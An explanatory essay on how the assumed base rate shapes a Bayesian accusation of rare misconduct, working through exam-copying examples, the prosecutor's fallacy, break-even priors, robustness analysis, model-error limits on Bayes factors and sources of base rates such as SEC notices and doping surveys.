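# How the assumed base rate affects a Bayesian accusation of rare misconduct, and how to report it

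## Prior odds, Bayes factor and posterior odds

A Bayesian accusation of misconduct is a claim that someone is probably guilty, reached by combining statistical evidence with an estimate of how common the misconduct is. The evidence is usually a pattern that would be unlikely if the person were innocent, such as a chess player's moves matching a computer's too often, two exam scripts sharing too many wrong answers, or too many patients dying on one nurse's shifts. The method needs two inputs. The first is how probable guilt was before considering the evidence, and the second is how much more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. The first input is much easier to forget, but it can matter as much as the second when the misconduct is rare.

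### An examination with ten copiers

In a hypothetical examination, 10 of the 10,000 candidates copy from a neighbour. The examiners then run a test for suspiciously similar scripts, which flags 80% of the candidates who copied and 1 in 2,500 of those who did not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | about 4 | about 9,986 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 12 | about 9,988 | 10,000 |

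The examiners now have a list of about 12 names, 8 of them guilty, but the list doesn't show which 8. A flagged candidate is therefore guilty with a probability of about 8/12, or two thirds. The test is good by most standards, since it flags only 0.04% of honest candidates. But honest candidates outnumber copiers by 999 to 1, so that 0.04% comes to about 4 people.

The 10 in 10,000 is the base rate, the share of a stated group that commits the misconduct. That group, here everyone who sat the exam, is the reference class. A different group, such as those in the back row, might have a different rate. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test of this kind, for copying from AI assistants. The paper estimates that the test flags at least 95% of blind copiers and fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. On those estimates, a flagged student has about a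 92% probability of being guilty if 1% of students copy, and about 98% if 5% do.

### The same sum in odds

The calculation is faster in odds. The odds of guilt are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. Each candidate's prior odds, the odds of guilt before the test, are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A flag has a probability of 0.8 if the candidate copied and 0.0004 if the candidate did not. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under guilt than under innocence, which here is 0.8 divided by 0.0004, or 2,000. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives posterior odds of 2,000 to 999, or about 2 to 1.

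posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

In symbols, write G for the guilt hypothesis, I for the innocence hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(E | G) for the probability of E given G. Then:

P(G | E) / P(I | E) = [P(G) / P(I)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | I)]

This is the same counting as in the table. There are 10 × 0.8 flagged copiers and 9,990 × 0.0004 flagged honest candidates. Dividing the first product by the second gives the ratio of the two groups' sizes times the ratio of their flag rates.

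A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 2 give a probability of 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. The odds equal the probability divided by one minus the probability. Gamblers often quote odds against an event instead of for it, so odds of guilt of 1 to 999 become "999 to 1 against". In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence*, a report commissioned by a section of the Royal Statistical Society on medical staff suspected of killing patients, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) advise writers always to make clear whether their odds are for or against.

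The same report gives a medical example with the same prior odds as the examination. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects it in 9 out of 10 people who have it and wrongly gives a positive result for 1 in 100 who do not, so the Bayes factor is 90. A positive result therefore shortens the odds against disease from 999:1 to about 11.1:1, which gives the patient roughly a 1 in 12 chance of being ill. The result is not weak evidence, because it multiplied the odds of disease by 90, but the patient is still probably not ill. The strength of the evidence and the probability of the conclusion are separate quantities, and a sentence that gives only one of them is incomplete.

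Evidence can also lower the odds of guilt. In the examination, the Bayes factor for a candidate whom the test does not flag is about 0.2 (0.2 divided by 0.9996). That candidate's odds of guilt are 1 to 999 before the test and about 1 to 5,000 after it.

Forensic scientists usually call the Bayes factor the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) instead uses "Bayes factor" for the probability of the evidence under guilt divided by its overall probability, so readers comparing sources have to check which ratio the term refers to.

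Odds can be converted to a probability only if the hypotheses are exhaustive, meaning that they leave no other possibility open and their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the examiners compared just two accounts, that a candidate copied or that the candidate worked undisturbed. This leaves out the neighbour whose script the copier was reading, and whose answers match just as well. If there are 10 such neighbours and the test flags 8 of them, the list of flagged candidates grows to about 20. The odds of copying against working undisturbed are still correctly given as about 2 to 1, but the probability that a flagged candidate copied falls from two thirds to 8 in 20.

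### The prosecutor's fallacy

Four of the 12 candidates on the list are honest, so each has about a 1 in 3 chance of being honest. Suppose the chief examiner writes to one of the 12 that the chance is 1 in 2,500, because the test flags only 1 honest candidate in 2,500. The examiner is right about how often the test flags honest candidates, but understates the chance that this candidate is honest by a factor of more than 800. The 1 in 2,500 is the four as a share of all 9,990 honest candidates, while the 1 in 3 is the same four as a share of the 12 on the list.

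Treating the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The name comes from Thompson and Schumann (1987), *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. An experienced deputy district attorney had insisted to one of them that the probability of guilt is one minus the frequency of a matching trait. By this method, if the culprit and the defendant share a blood type that 10% of people have, the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann responded with an analogy. Suppose that every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does one person in ten in the general population. The attorney's method would make a man with a briefcase 90% likely to be a lawyer, which is far too high because people who aren't lawyers are so much more numerous.

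The size of the fallacy's error depends on the prior. In Thompson and Schumann's example, a suspect has a 20% probability of guilt before the blood test. The match raises it to 71%, but the fallacy would give 90%, an error that might or might not change a verdict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the defendant has a 1% prior probability of being the source of the blood, and 5% of unrelated people would match. After a match, there is still about an 83% chance that the blood came from someone else, while the fallacy would put that chance at 5%.

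Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, restates the error for experts who report a Bayes factor instead of a match frequency. These experts commit the fallacy when they treat the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, which is right only when the prior odds are exactly 1. The examiners would commit it by announcing odds of 2,000 to 1 that a flagged candidate copied. Those odds would be correct in a hall of 10,000 candidates where half copied, because the test would then flag 4,000 of 5,000 copiers and 2 of 5,000 honest candidates. A person who commits the fallacy has therefore assumed a prior probability of 50%, probably without noticing.

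Cuellar's example is a disguised murder case. The victim's jacket was missing a zipper pull tab, and a year later the police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. About 5 million such tabs were in circulation in the state, and Cuellar openly guesses that there were 100 times as many that would not have matched. The Bayes factor is therefore 101, but the prior odds that this tab came from this jacket are 1 to 505 million, so the posterior odds are only about 1 to 5 million. This prior is open to objection because it treats the tab as a random draw from every tab in the state. The police presumably had some reason to search this backyard, and the prior should reflect that reason too. Including it would change the posterior odds a great deal, but it would not justify the prosecutor's argument, which used no prior at all.

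### Why a p-value cannot give a probability of guilt

Many accusations rest on a p-value. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. In a misconduct case, the specified model is innocence. The 1 in 2,500 is a p-value of this sort because it is the probability that an honest candidate's script looks at least as suspicious as the test's cutoff. Wasserstein and Lazar add that a p-value is neither the probability that the hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data.

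An honest candidate's chance of being flagged can't by itself show how strongly a flag points to copying, because that also depends on a copier's chance of being flagged. If the examiners replaced their test with a lottery that picked 1 script in 2,500 at random, an honest candidate's chance of a flag would stay the same. But a copier's chance would now also be 1 in 2,500, so the Bayes factor would be 1 and a flag would be no evidence of copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example, from the forensic statisticians Triggs and Buckleton, in which a prosecutor points out that a child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do so. If 3% of abused children rock too, the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

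A smaller problem, which Green and colleagues note, is that a p-value covers all results at least as extreme as a given one, so it is also not quite the probability of the evidence given innocence that the Bayes factor uses. A script just past the examiners' cutoff and one far beyond it both meet the same 1-in-2,500 threshold, yet the second may be far stronger evidence. Examiners who know the exact score should ask how probable that score is for a copier and for an honest candidate.

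P-values are still useful. Green and colleagues compare them to the false positive rate of a medical test. A doctor wants to know that rate, but also how often the test detects the disease and how many people have it, and a p-value doesn't provide the equivalent of either.

### When the prior differs from the base rate

So far, every candidate has started from the base rate of 1 in 1,000. That is reasonable when the examiners know only that the candidate sat the paper, but they often know more. Thompson and Schumann define the prior as the estimate of guilt given everything known before the new evidence. Here "before" refers to the order in which evidence enters the calculation, which may differ from the order in which it was found.

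Suppose an invigilator reported seeing one candidate lean over to read a neighbour's script, and suppose such reports are 50 times more probable for copiers than for honest candidates. The report multiplies that candidate's prior odds of 1 to 999 by 50, giving roughly 1 to 20, and a flag then raises them to about 100 to 1. Another candidate sat the paper alone in a side room, where copying from a neighbour was close to impossible. If the examiners put the prior odds there at 1 to 100,000, the same flag gives posterior odds of only 1 to 50, and they should look for an innocent explanation. If a panel knows nothing about a candidate except the flag, the prior is the base rate of 0.1%. The flag is then not enough for a panel that wants to be 95% sure, which would need a prior of at least about 0.94%, the break-even prior for that threshold.

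The first of these calculations used Bayes' rule twice, and the posterior odds from the invigilator's report became the prior odds for the flag. Green and colleagues allow this provided each new probability takes account of the evidence already counted. If the invigilator came forward only after seeing the list of flagged names, the report and the flag are not independent evidence, and multiplying by the full 50 would count part of the flag twice.

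Where to enter the base rate is partly a matter of convention. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, suggests that prior odds of 1 may suit many cases and that base rates can be included with the rest of the evidence. This is compatible with Cuellar, who calls it a fallacy to assume prior odds of 1, because the error is to start at 1 to 1 and then leave out the base rate. Starting at 1 to 1, multiplying by 1/999 for the rarity of copying and then by 2,000 for the flag gives the same 2 to 1.

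Two careful people may still disagree about the prior, because they know different things or judge the same things differently. For this reason, in the scheme Cuellar adopts from the statistician Dennis Lindley, the expert supplies only the Bayes factor. The fact-finder, meaning the judge, jury or panel that decides what happened, supplies the prior odds.

### Priors of exactly zero or one

A fact-finder has wide freedom in choosing a prior, but no evidence can change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. If the prior probability of guilt is 0, the prior odds are 0, and multiplying them by any Bayes factor still gives 0. A panel that starts out certain of a candidate's honesty will remain certain despite a flag, a witness and a video. Likewise, a panel that starts out certain of guilt will remain certain despite any alibi. Cook (2008), in *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell*, gives the example of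 a drunk who correctly calls ten coin tosses in a row. Someone who began by thinking this impossible must go on thinking so, however long the run becomes.

Lindley named the remedy Cromwell's rule. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, the rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for what logic alone can settle, and its name recalls Oliver Cromwell, who once urged the Scottish church to consider that it might be wrong. A very small prior, such as one in a billion, expresses a strong opinion but is acceptable because enough evidence can overturn it.

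The distinction has mattered in court. In a Connecticut sexual assault case, the state's expert started from a prior of 50% and turned a DNA result into a 99.97% probability that the defendant had fathered the victim's fetus. In *State v. Skipper*, Callahan (1994) explained why the state supreme court ordered a new trial. Callahan reasoned that if the presumption of innocence requires a prior of zero, the probability of paternity will always be zero, so Bayes' theorem can work only if the presumption disappears. The arithmetic is right, but it is doubtful that the presumption requires a prior of zero. Green and colleagues distinguish a presumption of innocence from an assumption of innocence, and suggest that one way to formalise the presumption is to begin as though no evidence set the suspect apart from any other potential suspect. For a candidate in the examination hall, that starting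 point is 1 in 1,000.

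## How the posterior changes when the prior changes

Enough evidence can overturn any prior strictly between 0 and 1, but the amount needed depends on the prior. In the examination hall, a flag has a Bayes factor of 2,000 whatever the base rate. If 1 candidate in 1,000 copies, the probability that a flagged candidate is guilty is about 67%. That probability rises to about 95% if the rate is 1 in 100 and falls to about 17% if it is 1 in 10,000.

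### Odds and probabilities behave differently

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, B, so multiplying the prior odds by 10 multiplies the posterior odds by 10, whatever the value of B. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (2003) describes the logarithmic units that Alan Turing used while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. A ban is a factor of 10, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. A Bayes factor of 10,000 is therefore 40 decibans, and prior odds of 1 to 10,000 are minus 40 decibans. They add to 0, which means even posterior odds. A tenfold error in either the prior odds or B changes the result by 10 decibans.

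Probabilities can't keep growing tenfold, because they stop at 1. If the prior probability of guilt is p, then:

posterior probability = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

For rare misconduct, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the posterior depends almost entirely on how p compares with 1/B. When p is far below 1/B, the denominator is close to 1 and the posterior is roughly Bp, so a tenfold change in the prior changes the posterior about tenfold. When the prior odds are 1/B, the posterior is 50%, and changing the prior odds by a given factor has the largest effect in percentage points around this value. Prior odds of a tenth of 1/B give a posterior of 9%, while prior odds of ten times 1/B give 91%. When p is far above 1/B, the posterior is close to 1 and barely changes with the prior.

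| Prior probability | B = 100 | B = 10,000 | B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91.7% | 99.91% | 99.9991% |
| 1 in 500 | 16.7% | 95.2% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99% | 50.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.99% | 50.0% |

The probability of innocence still changes a good deal in the flat region. With B at 1,000,000, moving the prior from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the probability of guilt only from 99.95% to 99.0%, but makes innocence about 20 times as probable. If a sports body banned 1,000 players on evidence of this strength, an average of about 0.5 would be innocent in the first case and about 10 in the second.

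The same evidence can fall in any of these regions. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, imagine a bullet comparison with a Bayes factor of 10,000. If any of 100,000 guns could equally well have fired the bullet, the posterior odds for the matching gun are only about 1 to 10. If there are just 4 candidate guns, they put the odds at 2,500 to 1. (They multiply by a prior probability of 1/4. Using the prior odds, 1 to 3, gives about 3,300 to 1.)

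### The break-even prior

A reader who can't name a prior may still be able to say whether it is above or below a certain value. Suppose a panel will act only if the probability of guilt reaches some threshold t, which it has chosen by weighing wrongful accusations against missed ones. The posterior odds must then be at least t/(1 − t). Dividing by B gives the smallest prior odds that will do:

break-even prior odds = [t / (1 − t)] / B

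A threshold of 95% means posterior odds of 19 to 1. With B at 10,000, the break-even prior odds are 19/10,000, a probability of about 1 in 527. The break-even prior is about 1 in 6 with B at 100, and about 1 in 53,000 with B at 1,000,000. With B at 10,000, raising the threshold to 99% raises the break-even prior from about 1 in 527 to about 1 in 102.

With the middle figure, someone unsure whether the base rate is 1 in 20 or 1 in 200 doesn't need to decide, because both are above 1 in 527. They would need to find out more if they were unsure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, because 1 in 527 lies between those two rates.

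*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) describes what may be the first calculation of this kind, which Good published in 1950. It concerned extrasensory perception, on which believers and sceptics will probably never share a prior. Good imagined someone guessing random digits from 0 to 9. A person with perfect perception would get them all right, while luck alone would produce n correct guesses with a probability of 1 in 10ⁿ, so B is 10ⁿ. Someone should therefore think extrasensory perception more likely than not after 3 correct guesses if their prior odds were above 1 in 1,000, and after 20 if their prior odds were above 1 in 10²⁰.

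Good called this the device of imaginary results, because nobody has to run the experiment. The physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended it for discovering one's own prior. His chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003) explains that people have a clear sense of plausibility only near even odds, so the method is to imagine evidence accumulating until one no longer knows what to think. A panel member who would be undecided after evidence with a Bayes factor of 10,000 in favor of misconduct has prior odds of about 1 to 10,000.

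Later work applied the idea to scientific findings. In 2001 Matthews asked how sceptical a reader would have to be to remain unconvinced by a statistically significant result. In 2013 Held worked out which priors would make a p-value equal the probability that there is no effect, as many people wrongly take it to be. In 2017 and 2019 David Colquhoun fixed the risk of a false positive at a chosen level, such as 5%, and solved for the prior. Held and colleagues calculate that a result with p = 0.05 can meet that 5% standard only if the prior probability of no effect was at most 10% to 28%. The limit depends on how one converts the p-value into a Bayes factor, and all the conversions favour the effect as much as their assumptions allow. An accuser whose only evidence is p = 0.05 would therefore need a panel that already thought the accused at least 72% likely to be guilty. At p = 0.005, even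 the most generous conversion requires a prior probability of guilt of about 20%.

Working backwards to a break-even prior doesn't let an accuser choose the answer if the base rate comes from somewhere else and the accuser only compares the two. Some statisticians object that an accuser can pick whatever prior gives the desired answer. That would be a fair complaint against an accuser who calculated a break-even prior of 1 in 527 and then announced that 1 player in 500 cheats.

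### One person who is unsure of the base rate

A chess federation's statistician might think that the cheating rate is equally likely to be 1 player in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The statistician's prior for a player about whom nothing else is known is then the average of the two rates, about 1 in 198. If B is 10,000, this prior gives a posterior of 98%, and the spread of the rates around their average makes no difference. Averaging the posteriors from the two rates, 99% and 50%, would wrongly give 74.5%.

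The proof is short. Let r be the unknown base rate and m its mean. For a given r, the probability that the player is guilty and the evidence appears is r × P(E | G). The probability that the player is innocent and the evidence appears is (1 − r) × P(E | I). If P(E | G) and P(E | I) do not depend on r, averaging over r replaces r with m in both expressions. Dividing the first by the second gives:

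P(G | E) / P(I | E) = [m / (1 − m)] × B

The 74.5% figure is wrong because it was calculated as if the two rates were still equally probable after the evidence appeared. Such evidence appears about 50 times as often at a rate of 1 in 100 as at the lower rate, so the statistician should favour the higher rate after seeing it.

The mean is much closer to the high rate than most people would guess. A prior of 1 in 1,000, midway between the two rates on a logarithmic scale, would have given a posterior of only 91%. Using the midpoint instead of the mean is also an easy mistake to make with a method that Good proposed in 2003. Good disliked describing an uncertain probability by an interval, because its ends are arbitrary, and preferred a normal curve for the logarithm of the odds. If that curve is centred on odds of 1 to 1,000, with quartiles at a third and three times those odds, the mean probability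 is about 1 in 280. The mean is the right prior, and the centre of the curve is too low by a factor of more than three.

The proof assumes that B does not depend on the base rate. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* points out that a likelihood ratio does not vary with prevalence, unlike the proportion of reported matches that are correct. This holds for a test with known error rates, but an accuser may have estimated those rates from a group that includes undetected cheats. If the examiners had assumed that everyone in the hall was honest, they would have counted all 12 flags as false alarms. Their estimate of the false alarm rate would have been three times too high and their Bayes factor three times too low, and more copiers would have made the error larger. The result also applies to only one accused person at a time. When two players from the same group are accused, the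 spread matters again, because the guilt of one is evidence that the base rate is high.

### Readers who disagree

Averaging two disputed priors does not settle the dispute. If a journalist believes that 1 player in 100 cheats and the accused player's lawyer believes that 1 in 10,000 does, the average is 1 in 198, which neither of them believes. An article written for both has to give both posteriors, 99% from the journalist's prior and 50% from the lawyer's.

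Robust Bayesian analysis is the study of how conclusions vary over a set of priors. *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) distinguishes a global analysis, which finds the full range of a result as the prior varies within the set, from a local one, which measures the effect of very small changes. With two exhaustive hypotheses and a fixed B, the posterior always rises with the prior, so a global analysis only needs the posterior at the two ends of the set. B can vary too. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes the general method, which combines every prior in one set with every likelihood in another. If the journalist and the lawyer also disagree about whether B is 1,000 or 10,000, the range widens to between 9% and 99%.

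A local sensitivity analysis, which changes the prior only slightly, can be falsely reassuring. At a posterior of 99%, raising the prior odds by a tenth adds less than 0.1 of a percentage point, but cutting them by a factor of 100 lowers the posterior to about 50%. Estimates of the base rate of rare misconduct can easily differ by factors of 10 or 100, so an accusation needs a global analysis, which varies the prior across the full range of plausible values.

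Whoever chooses the set of priors has to restrict it, because allowing every prior between 0 and 1 makes every posterior between 0 and 1 possible. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) uses a standard compromise, which keeps a favoured prior but gives a small share of belief, ε, to other opinions. Suppose the favoured prior is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1%. If the other opinions can be anything, this slight doubt can raise the prior about a hundredfold, to 1 in 99, but can barely lower it. With B at 10,000, the posterior then ranges from 50% to 99%.

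Variation in the posterior may not matter if the decision stays the same. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) describes robust Bayesianism as roughly the view that statistical decisions should be stable under a variety of priors. With B at 10,000 and a 95% threshold, a panel whose members' priors run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 500 can agree to act, although their probabilities of innocence differ by a factor of about 50. They can't agree if one member's prior is 1 in 10,000. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) objects that it is unclear what belief anyone can state unless the result is practically the same under every choice. This is a serious problem for a panel that has to reach one verdict, and the panel must either narrow its set of priors or decline to act. It is much less of a problem for an author with many readers, since each can look up the result for their own prior.

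### Does strong evidence wash out the prior?

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, are less worried about disagreement over the prior. They argue that evidence is often so strong, as with DNA in paternity cases, that the prior is "washed out" and judges will reach the same conclusion whether their prior odds were 1:2, 1:1,000 or 1:1,000,000.

They state as a principle that the influence of the prior odds on the posterior odds diminishes as B grows. Taken literally, that is wrong, and it conflicts with their own observation that increasing the prior odds tenfold increases the posterior odds tenfold. The highest of their three prior odds is 500,000 times the lowest, so the posterior odds will differ by the same factor whatever B is. The posterior probabilities do eventually converge, but only when B is very large. With B at 10,000, the three priors give 99.98%,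 91% and 1%. With B at 1,000,000, they give 99.9998%, 99.9% and 50%. All three reach 95% only when B is at least 19 million, and 99% only when it is at least 99 million.

Calculated Bayes factors for DNA profiles can be that large, but most evidence of misconduct can't produce one. The examiners' flag has a Bayes factor of 2,000, and 19 million is nearly 10,000 times larger. Even in forensic laboratories, evidence may be much weaker than the words used to describe it. Aggadi and colleagues estimated Bayes factors from firearms examiners' answers in a test where the truth was known. For one pair of bullets from the same gun, 30 of 52 examiners declared an identification. That term may imply a Bayes factor of 10,000 or more, but the estimate was only 5.4. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports a pair of face images for which most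 examiners chose "strong support" and the calculated Bayes factor was about 27. On a European forensic scale, that phrase is reserved for values from 10,000 to 1,000,000. A judge could be badly mistaken to conclude from the words "strong support" that the prior no longer matters.

Bozza and colleagues give sounder advice when they recommend varying the prior and treating a lack of robustness as a reason to doubt the case. This is a good test, but many accusations of rare misconduct will fail it.

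Gathering more data does not always help, because B can itself contain a prior. "The candidate copied" does not specify how much the candidate copied, so P(E | G) is an average over the possible amounts, weighted by how probable the analyst considered each one beforehand. Suppose a candidate's similarity score is 2.5 standard deviations above the honest average, and honest scores follow a normal curve. If the analyst assumes that copying adds anything from 0 to 5 standard deviations, all equally probable, B is about 11. If the assumed range is 0 to 100, B is about 0.57, and the same score is evidence of innocence, because under that assumption most copiers would have scored far higher. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that such a reversal can occur in one statistical model when only the scale of the prior inside B changes. An accuser who reports B should therefore state the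 assumptions about how the guilty behave that were used to calculate it, and vary those assumptions too.

### How model error limits the Bayes factor

A Bayes factor of a billion would outweigh any reasonable prior, but only if the accuser's model of innocent behaviour is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) studies this problem in estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report estimates the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

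The same reasoning applies to P(E | I). Let q be the probability that the model of innocence is wrong, and let f be the probability that an innocent person would produce this evidence if it is. P(E | I) is then at least q × f, however small a number the model gives. Since P(E | G) can't exceed 1:

B ≤ 1 / (q × f)

If q is 1 in 1,000 and f is 1 in 100, B can't be more than 100,000, even if the calculation gave a billion. For a judge whose prior odds of guilt were 1 to 1,000,000, a B of a billion would give posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 for guilt, while a B of 100,000 would give 10 to 1 against. The limit applies only to flaws that make innocent people look guilty. If an error turned a true figure of 1 in 100 million into 1 in a billion, B would still be 100 million.

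q is hard to estimate, but it is unlikely to be as low as one in a million. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. Neither figure measures how often accusations of misconduct go wrong. Most of the statistical errors would not change a verdict, but many published accusations have had no peer review.

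Laboratory error limits the Bayes factor of a DNA match in the same way. If a DNA profile occurs in one person in 90 billion but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, the Bayes factor of a reported match is at most about 10,000. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* records the suggestion that match probabilities are irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial when they are far smaller than the chance of tampering, contamination or laboratory error.

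More evidence of the same kind can even lower the Bayes factor. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If witnesses are independent, ten who all pick the suspect give a Bayes factor of roughly 800,000. Now suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness to a biased line-up has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. The Bayes factor then peaks at about 15 with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 1.4 with ten, because so much agreement suggests a biased line-up. With a prior of 50%, the probability of guilt stays below 95% however many witnesses agree. In an examination, the equivalent flaw might be that both candidates had memorised the same tutor's mistaken notes. Each further wrong answer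 they shared would then add little to the case for copying.

Very large Bayes factors also arise when a model extends beyond its data. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* describes a system whose Bayes factors mostly lay between 1/1,000 and 1,000, but a few were as high as 10 billion. Those came from a range of scores with hardly any examples, where the software had drawn a smooth curve across the gap. The paper limits them with ELUB, a method that sets upper and lower bounds based on the available data.

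An accuser can best reduce q, and so raise the limit, by adding a second line of evidence that would not fail for the same reason as the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A video of the candidate copying would count as a second argument, but another statistical test on the same two scripts would not if it also assumed that the candidates had different tutors.

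## Where the prior probability of misconduct comes from

A panel that has worked out its break-even prior still has to decide whether its own prior is above or below it. It might count past offenders, survey people anonymously about what they have done, count everyone who could have committed the offence, or start from a number the law prescribes. For the same accused person, these methods can give priors that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

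### Offenders whom nobody catches

Since 1982 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has published notices naming companies it has cited for accounting misconduct. *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) uses these notices to estimate how many companies cheat. Its data cover 6,641 profitable American companies from 2004 to 2010, or 25,889 company-years. The SEC issued a notice for 0.5% of those company-years.

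Anyone who takes 0.5% as the base rate is assuming that the SEC catches every offender. The general relationship is:

share who cheat = share caught cheating / detection rate

The notices supply the 0.5% but not the share of offenders the SEC catches. If the SEC catches 10% of offenders, 5% of companies cheat, and if it catches only 0.5%, every company cheats. The notices alone therefore show that the share of companies that cheat is between 0.5% and 100%. Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified. Collecting more notices would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but barely narrow this range.

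Hahn and colleagues had to assume the rest, and they set the average detection rate at 30%. Dividing 0.5% by 30% gives about 1.7%, but that is right only if the SEC is equally likely to catch every offender. Suppose it catches 50% of offenders in one half of the market and 10% in the other, which still averages 30%. If it cites 0.5% of the companies in each half, then 1% of the first half and 5% of the second half cheat, or 3% overall. In the models that Hahn and colleagues used, detection varied with the year, press coverage and whether whistleblowers in the industry could earn rewards. None of the eight versions they tried put the prevalence above 15%, which is 30 times the share that the SEC cited.

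The assumptions even affected which companies looked suspicious. When Hahn and colleagues assumed that detection didn't depend on a company's cash, companies with a lot of cash seemed less likely to cheat. The relationship reversed when they assumed that spare cash makes misconduct easier to hide. An earlier study by Wang had avoided such choices by assuming a specific formula for who cheats and who gets caught. In simulated data, Wang's method was more accurate than theirs when the formula was true, but badly wrong when it wasn't.

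An event that suddenly raises the detection rate is more informative. After the Enron scandal destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, new auditors examined the books of its former clients. As Hahn and colleagues report, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this episode to estimate the prevalence of misconduct at between 4.74% and 15%. Agreement among prevalence estimates offers limited reassurance, because studies that make similar assumptions about detection will produce similar estimates. If the evidence against a company has a Bayes factor of 100, the probability of guilt is 33% with a base rate of 0.5% and 95% with a base rate of 15%.

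### Anonymous surveys

Surveys can count offenders who haven't been caught, if they answer honestly. In a randomised-response survey, chance decides whether each person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, and only that person knows which, so no single yes is an admission of misconduct. Suppose two thirds of athletes answer "Have you doped?" and the other third answer a question to which half of all people would say yes. One sixth of all respondents will then say yes to the harmless question. If 40% say yes in total, the remaining 23% must have said yes to the doping question. Only two thirds of respondents answered that question, so about 35% of athletes have doped.

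Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, questioned 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. They estimated that 43.6% of those at the athletics world championships had doped in the past year, and 57.1% of those at the Pan-Arab Games. If the survey is right, doping in elite athletics isn't rare. They also note that 1% to 2% of samples in official drug testing are positive, and that the estimate based on athletes' long-term biological records is about 14%. With a Bayes factor of 100, prior probabilities of 1.5%, 14% and 43.6% give posteriors of 60%, 94% and 99%.

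Estimates for research fraud are closer together. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) used randomised response with Dutch academics and estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled earlier surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. The older question was broader but produced the lower figure, perhaps because more people confess under randomised response, where a yes can't incriminate them.

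Carelessness is another possible explanation. If 4% of respondents in the doping example ignored the instructions and answered at random, a true rate of 1% would look like 3%, while a true rate of 44% would hardly change. Randomised response is therefore least reliable for the rarest misconduct, for which an accuser most needs a good base rate.

Online chess sites rely mainly on their own detection. In October 2022 Chess.com, the largest of them, said it believed that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat. Like the SEC's notices, a count of closed accounts misses everyone who escapes detection. The total number of players may also include many people who played a few games and left, which would make the share of cheaters lower than it is among regular players.

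The base rate also has to cover the same period as the accusation. The 0.5% for accounting misconduct is a rate per company-year, so it is too low for a claim that a company cheated at some point in a decade. The share of chess players who ever cheat is too high for a claim about one game.

### One accused person with three base rates

Suppose the examiners suspect a candidate who sat in the back rows and was retaking the paper. They have reliable figures for how many candidates of each kind copied in previous years, and the test has flagged this candidate with the usual Bayes factor of 2,000.

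| Reference class | Candidates | Copiers | Base rate | Probability of guilt after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the hall | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 67% |
| Back rows | 500 | 4 | 1 in 125 | 94% |
| Retaking the paper | 2,500 | 1 | 1 in 2,500 | 44% |

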